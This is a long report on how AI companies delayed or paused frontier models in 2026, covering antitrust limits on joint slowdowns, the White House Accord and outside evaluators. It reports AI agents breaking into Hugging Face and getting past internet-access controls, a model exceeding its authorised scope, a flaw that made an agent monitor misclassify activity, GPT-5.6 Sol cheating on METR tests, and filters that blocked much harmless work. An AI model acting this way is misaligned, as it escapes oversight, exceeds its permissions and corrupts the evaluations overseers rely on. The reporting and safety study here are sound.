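These head starts were much shorter than the two months for Mythos Preview. This may be partly because Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise and defenders already had strong tools by autumn. Companies also became better at separating a model's dangerous abilities from the rest. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. In Fable, automatic filters block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offers it mainly to vetted organisations. Claude Enterprise customers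 outside the cybersecurity vetting programme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

This arrangement replaces a delay for everyone with a permanent restriction for most people, who have some of their requests blocked. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the protection is just as strong. If that is right, the old filters were blocking a lot of harmless work.

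### How long did Google restrict Argon?

Google also restricted Gemini 4 Argon when it introduced the model in early October, but reports conflict on how long the restriction lasted. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* describes Argon as still available only to a limited number of organisations through Google's Fairwind Program when Google launched Neon seven weeks later, but Newsbricks mentions an earlier release of Argon to consumers and enterprises. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app's model menu. Argon is unlikely to have been in that menu unless ordinary users could choose it, so the restriction probably ended within weeks.

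Restricting access to individual models did not stop Google from releasing four Gemini 4 models between 1 October and 18 November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* dates the first, Argon, to 1 October and counts Neon as the fourth in roughly seven weeks. Google lists Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon among its November launches in *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Some accounts start the period in mid-October, which would fit the date when Argon reached more users, if Newsbricks is right that this came a couple of weeks before Carbon.

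### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI held back at an earlier stage, during training. On 18 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders don't know what launch date OpenAI originally planned, so they can't tell how much the pauses delayed the model, if at all.

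Another pause followed within weeks, after an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It must have lifted at least part of the pause by November, because customers use GPT-6.2 Astra, a new top model, with tools.

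OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models when it paused for the second time. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model that same week, ten days after Amodei's September essay. Google introduced Argon about a week later. TechRadar reports that Anthropic had itself paused some higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly responding to trouble with their own models, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did.

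### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is the year's clearest case of a poor safety result stopping a planned public release.

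The failure is surprising because the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on the same kind of problem. According to The Insider, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in an internal test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, even without its normal safeguards, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. A company therefore can't rely on one model's good results to approve the next one for release, even when the version number barely changes.

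OpenAI seems to have skipped GPT-6.1 Astra rather than repairing it and releasing it under that name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that the smaller 6.1 model reached customers and the larger one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new flagship than OpenAI had intended.

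Anthropic and Google both released models that month. Yet OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but this one suggests that the company could still compete after skipping one release.

A company that holds back a flagship model may lose revenue. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI had also cut prices on its cheaper models, which it said increased usage, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from Astra.

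### Anthropic's postponed training run

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, though no incident forced it to. Amodei also announced that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

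Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic postponed the general release of "some advanced models" that did not meet its standards for more capable systems, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company was improving its tools for detecting misuse in the meantime, and that it separately delayed the full internal deployment of one model. Neither report names the models, gives new dates, or places these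 postponements after the release of Fable 5.2. The two reports therefore do not support the impression, given by some of the reporting, that Anthropic had put all further frontier releases on hold after Fable 5.2.

The training delay involved 100 or so additional people, about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300. Smaller research projects continued, and the company had a new model on sale. The delay could hurt the company more later if its next generation of models arrives six weeks late and a rival releases one first.

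The delay also looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is now working. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because of the company's own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. If that estimate is right, even after stopping completely for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it previously made in about 92.

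### Can shareholders force a release?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, though Google and Meta also build frontier models and have had public shareholders for years. Anthropic's investors depend almost entirely on Claude, while Google's and Meta's are also invested in advertising businesses.

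Investors have a clear reason to want frequent releases. Anthropic tells them that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. A slowdown is harder to absorb because the company has committed to about $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under noncancelable agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of the infrastructure bills are fixed, so if a delay reduces sales, those bills don't fall to match. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports.

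However, shareholders cannot simply vote for an earlier release. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders can vote on these matters, but the founders can outvote them. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and says that public shareholders have "zero voice". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with its stated mission of developing AI responsibly.

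The founders therefore have the power to wait, but they also have a lot of money at stake. Together the seven own about 10% of the company, which was worth almost $150 billion at the offer price. Many employees also own shares. Pressure to release a model can therefore come from inside the company, even without a vote by outside shareholders.

Anthropic could easily afford a delay like the one it announced. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81.3 billion in the listing. Six weeks of revenue at its third-quarter rate is roughly $8 billion, and postponing a training run does not stop current sales. A delay of a year or more would be harder to afford because those computing bills would still come due.

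Investors may sometimes prefer a delay, because waiting a few weeks can be cheaper than fixing or withdrawing a model later. Anthropic warns that dangerous abilities discovered after release could force it to withdraw, retrain or modify a model at significant expense. The company also acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A promise of constant releases makes it harder to do both in time.

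The listing price is poor evidence of how investors see the delay, because Amodei did not set out the six-week postponement until 30 November, eleven days after trading began. Investors had paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day.

OpenAI, by contrast, has postponed its own listing. Altman argued that going public now would be ill-advised, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) connects the decision to mounting safety risks. Staying private avoids a daily share price, but OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to fund it. It was seeking their commitments in October, weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

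### What does one company's restraint achieve?

Holding back a model works best when the danger comes from that model and someone can use the extra time to reduce it. Mythos Preview fits this description well because Anthropic controlled access, and the organisations that received the model early could repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive Claude models throughout the year, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. OpenAI also kept a model with a known fault away from customers when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may still have used the model internally.

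The benefit of holding back a model fades once rivals have similar ones. No company in these cases is known to have postponed a release because a competitor had done so, and in Gan's model one company's restraint brings only about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would. The less demanding practice of giving cyber defenders early access did spread, with Anthropic using it in April and Google in October. One company may have copied the other, or both may have been responding to the same danger.

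Anthropic appears to accept this limit. Mowshowitz reads its stock-market filing as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that pacing the frontier has to apply across the industry. A six-week postponement is consistent with that position, because it is short enough for Anthropic to remain among the leaders. The position is harder to reconcile with the larger claim that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out. The people making the judgement would also be running a company whose business plan depends on AI being safe to build.

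The 2026 cases show that companies can wait for weeks, and sometimes for two months, without losing their competitive position. No leading company in these cases gave up its position for safety. Amodei says that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, partly because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

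## Can AI companies agree to slow down together?

The companies that held back models in 2026 acted separately. They could instead agree on common safety standards, on sharing information, or on a limit on speed. Under a common standard, every company runs the same tests or uses the same safeguards, and releases a model whenever it passes. Companies that share information warn one another about attacks and dangerous abilities, but each decides for itself how to respond. A limit on speed restricts how fast the companies develop models or how soon they release them. AI companies have been making agreements on standards and information sharing for several years. No group of frontier developers has announced a joint limit on speed, and such an agreement could be illegal in the United States.

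### Earlier agreements

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. Several signatories had published no framework by the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025, and they faced no penalty.

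The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an industry body for safety research and shared practices. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also working together to stop Chinese groups from copying their models. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that in September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. A warning from a rival might persuade a company to delay a model, but the company would still choose the release date.

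### The call for a joint limit

More than 1,000 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. They argued that separate decisions by companies were not enough because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the US government to act, and did not propose a private deal between their employers.

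The second of three steps proposed in Amodei's September essay is "democratic coordination", in which frontier companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes how this might work. For example, if a model reached a certain skill level in breaking into computers, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment tests before developing or deploying it further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thought the government could stay out of the discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

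Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that they endorsed "variations" of the proposal. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane likewise said that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety. That is probably true, but they might need one to limit their speed. The quick endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the four companies wanted the same limit, or that they all wanted a limit at all.

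Hassabis was already working on an organisation that could write common standards. He had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to concentrate on broader questions about advanced AI and its governance. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, reports that he and his team want to create an oversight body that would set standards and run as a public-private partnership. Its effect on release dates would depend on whether companies had to join and whether it could require them to delay a release.

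### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI.

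The Accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including an opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four layers of controls:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
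- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and has no penalties. The Accord states that turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense later.

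Nothing in the Accord's four layers limits speed. Companies promise to repair any failing controls that an auditor finds, but not to stop training or releasing models in the meantime. Gan applies his racing model to the Accord and finds that audits can reduce the danger by improving safety work. The race doesn't slow, because each company still gains just as much from moving faster. Leaving out speed probably made the Accord easier to sign. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both argued against a coordinated slowdown that month, signed alongside Amodei.

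### Why a joint delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains someone. A court would have to answer several questions to decide whether a joint slowdown breaks the law.

An antitrust inquiry would begin with whether the companies had agreed to anything. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes. It may even copy a rival's announced delay, provided the two have not agreed to act together.

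If a court found that there was an agreement, it would then decide which legal standard to apply. Some agreements between rivals are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without investigating their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. An agreement to delay better models could count as restricting output, because customers would receive less than competition would have given them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

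The choice between the two tests could decide the case. Holland & Knight warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented defendants too poor to pay jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled that their boycott was illegal per se, despite their good intentions.

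Even the rule of reason leaves limited room for safety arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes models dangerous would be making a similar argument.

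Some specialists think a joint delay could survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which rivals may accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For instance, two companies building a shared testing system might agree not to release a model until its test is finished. This argument is more convincing for a short delay tied to specific work than for a general promise to develop AI more slowly.

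In Gan's model, even purely selfish companies would be better off if they all slowed down together. That makes it more plausible that an agreement could last, but it also gives antitrust enforcers a reason for suspicion, because rivals who would all gain from competing less have the usual motive for a cartel.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they want to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September. They also claim that slower progress will make subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the July employee letter as an early sign of coordination.

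The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US law generally protects such requests, even when rivals make them together and the regulation would reduce competition. The companies can therefore campaign jointly for a legal limit on their pace, even though they might not be allowed to agree on one privately.

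The case looks difficult on the public evidence. A company's leader can praise a rival's proposal without agreeing to follow it, and the leaders endorsed different versions. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models, and OpenAI paused training that month because of trouble with its own agents. An agreement can be illegal before anyone carries it out, but subscribers seeking compensation must also show that it harmed them.

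### A standard that causes delay

Courts usually treat safety standards more leniently than limits on output, because common standards can improve products and help buyers compare them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that develop standards. Participants in a joint research project who notify the government in advance are also liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for pacing agreements. For standards work, the Act mainly protects the organisation rather than the participating companies.

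A standard can still slow releases. Suppose the companies agree that any model able to attack a bank's computers needs safeguards that pass a certain test. One company might need two weeks to pass and another three months, so they would keep competing to be ready first. An agreement that nobody releases such a model before March would remove that competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that AI companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown, and that they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. Zuckerberg, who opposes a joint slowdown, similarly says that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is very different from giving up on building better cars.

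However, the delay would last only as long as the standard is hard to meet, and the companies writing it have reasons to choose poor tests. They could pick tests that their own models already pass, or protect themselves from smaller competitors by picking tests that only a rich company can afford. aicentral argues in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company helping to set a threshold also gains influence over when its competitors' models reach the market.

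Makers of physical products have used safety standards to block competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit filled a National Fire Protection Association meeting with their own recruits to vote down the use of plastic conduit, which they claimed was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court upheld the finding against them in 1988. Companies can also break the law by agreeing not to exceed a standard. According to Clubic, European regulators fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would face the same risk if they agreed not to exceed a shared level of testing.

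### What permission could the government give?

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust law, published a statement assuring companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about AI attacks and faults, but warns that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

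The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between rivals in December 2024, more than two decades after their last update. Aicentral reports that the Trump administration began consulting on replacements in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes them as still in preparation in July.

A group of companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The companies describe a specific plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. A favourable letter makes a lawsuit by the federal government unlikely, but customers and state governments can still sue, and the department can change its mind. Courts may find the department's view persuasive but do not have to follow it.

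A statutory exemption would give stronger protection, because Congress can also block private lawsuits. Congress could attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a requirement that a government official attend every meeting. The Defense Production Act provides some precedent, since it gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain agreements under government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

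The president's signature on the Accord does not exempt companies from antitrust law, including at the standards meetings that the Accord promises. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known about their price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it.

### What officials said in 2026

Officials have offered to clarify the rules but have shown little interest in an exemption. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

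Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming two days later. He said that the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance and that any frontier company with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. Koenig describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

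Two former Biden administration officials also rejected the idea. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

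These statements mostly concern cooperation on safety, about which they are reassuring. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But none of this establishes that rival companies may agree to train more slowly. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether agreements to slow the rollout of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

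### How would anyone catch a cheat?

Even with legal permission, each company would need some confidence that its rivals were keeping the agreement. A joint release date is the easiest promise to check, because everyone can see a public launch. Companies could still argue about what counts as a release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations before offering a public version, and companies would have to decide whether their agreement allowed such limited access. An agreement on release dates would also leave each company free to use its unreleased models to build better ones.

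A limit on training is harder to check. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the machines inside are training a new model or serving customers. Better methods also let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. A limit on using AI to improve AI would be harder still to enforce, because someone would have to sort a company's research projects into permitted and forbidden ones. Anthropic makes that judgement itself under its 14-day waiting period.

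Verifying a limit also creates an antitrust problem, because rivals would want to know one another's training plans, capabilities and release schedules. Mondaq advises companies to keep this kind of information out of their safety discussions, since it could also help them coordinate other decisions. An independent body could instead inspect each company and tell the others only whether it had complied. Amodei intends his embedded evaluators to make pacing commitments verifiable in this way.

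A company caught breaking the agreement then has to face some consequence. Without government help, the obvious punishment is for everyone else to speed up again, which ends the slowdown. The other companies could try to cut that company off from chips or cloud computing, and Nvidia, the main chip supplier, has signed the Accord. But a joint refusal to deal with a competitor could violate the Sherman Act. It would also have little effect on developers who never joined, including those in China, whose participation depends partly on talks between governments.

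### How INPO and FINRA got their force

Some industries have policed themselves with more success. The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant, then grades the plant's performance. It does not publish the grades, but it has shown them to the companies' chief executives as a group, which embarrasses the heads of badly run companies in front of their peers.

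Nuclear power companies had a strong reason to take part in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, as the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They also had a financial reason, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

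INPO also worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the operator for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the operator a scathing report on its management, and senior executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked far better once the plant had stopped earning money.

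As in the nuclear industry, a disaster at one AI company would hurt all the others, but AI companies compete harder. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant. An AI company that reveals how it works may lose customers to the rival it has helped. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has also never decided when a new reactor may open, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does that.

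The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers, who compete for customers. Its predecessor grew out of a 1938 law that let the industry regulate itself under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine a broker or bar one from the business, while the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can also affect timing, because in many public offerings the banks may not sell the securities until it accepts the terms of their pay.

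Government supervision also reduces the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commission rates were immune from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. An AI standards body could gain similar protection if a law gave a public agency close control over its rules, but being a public-private partnership would not be enough.

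FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. But FINRA's members cannot escape its decisions by resigning and carrying on as before, whereas companies that signed the White House Accord could.

### Should the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf argues against Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and the record of these two bodies supports part of his case. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that an inspector who depends on a company's money and goodwill will eventually serve that company.

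Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone else. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

Ramos is more sympathetic to a slowdown. She thinks companies need more time to consider what they have built, but she doesn't think those who profit from a product should be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She criticises Hassabis's proposed body for giving companies too much influence over how it is organised and funded. She also suspects that Amodei's plan could be an attempt to avoid stricter regulation. She argues that people would have less reason to distrust a slowdown if the government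 called for it. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise stresses that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

The companies defend self-regulation in different ways. Zuckerberg and Huang think each company can manage its own risks because unsafe products lose customers. OpenAI makes the more practical argument that companies can begin safety work now, and Lehane points to airlines as an industry whose members help one another with safety. Voluntary work can start quickly and draw on people who know the models, while Congress may take years to pass anything.

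Amodei has moved closest to his critics. In his November essay he wrote that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", according to UA.News. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for tighter rules that day. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that the government should be able to compel companies, but they still disagree about how far those companies should shape the law. Karpf's suspicion would be easier to dismiss if Anthropic supported a rule that disadvantaged it more than its rivals, such as a compulsory delay that applied only to the leading company.

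## What can independent evaluators do to a release date?

All six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to use outside evaluators, even Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders oppose a joint slowdown. Evaluators can almost never forbid a release, so they can affect its date only by finding something that changes the mind of someone who can. Their influence therefore depends heavily on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

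### Testing a model, auditing a company, working inside it

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside evaluations of frontier models have tested a single model before its release. The evaluator sends the model tasks through an API and studies the answers. A serious test needs more access than a paying customer gets. The evaluator may ask for a version without safety filters, since a filter can hide an ability that an attacker later unlocks. It may also ask for the model's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before answering.

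Such a test can't show whether the developer guards the model's weights properly or would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved, but an audit covers both questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor therefore needs to interview staff and see confidential records of how the company trains its models, divides its computing power and makes safety decisions.

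An embedded evaluator usually works in the company's offices, with roughly the access of an employee who assesses risks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw, in which changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send Claude questions through an API could hardly have found it.

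An embedded evaluator can carry out an audit, and audits often include tests of models. These arrangements affect release dates differently because the outsider arrives at different times. Testers usually get a model when it is nearly finished and the company is planning its launch. An embedded evaluator can notice a problem during training, when fixing it disrupts fewer plans.

### One evaluation from access to publication

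In June, METR (2026) published an account of how it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version without safety restrictions, and let it read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not state how many days it had for the evaluation.

METR's main test measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some cases the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

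The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Because its own test had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

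OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that the evaluation delayed the model, but a stricter rule might have. If OpenAI had promised to hold back any model unless an outsider could show that its time horizon was below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring and failed under the other two methods. An uncertain finding delays a release only if someone has decided beforehand to count uncertainty against the model.

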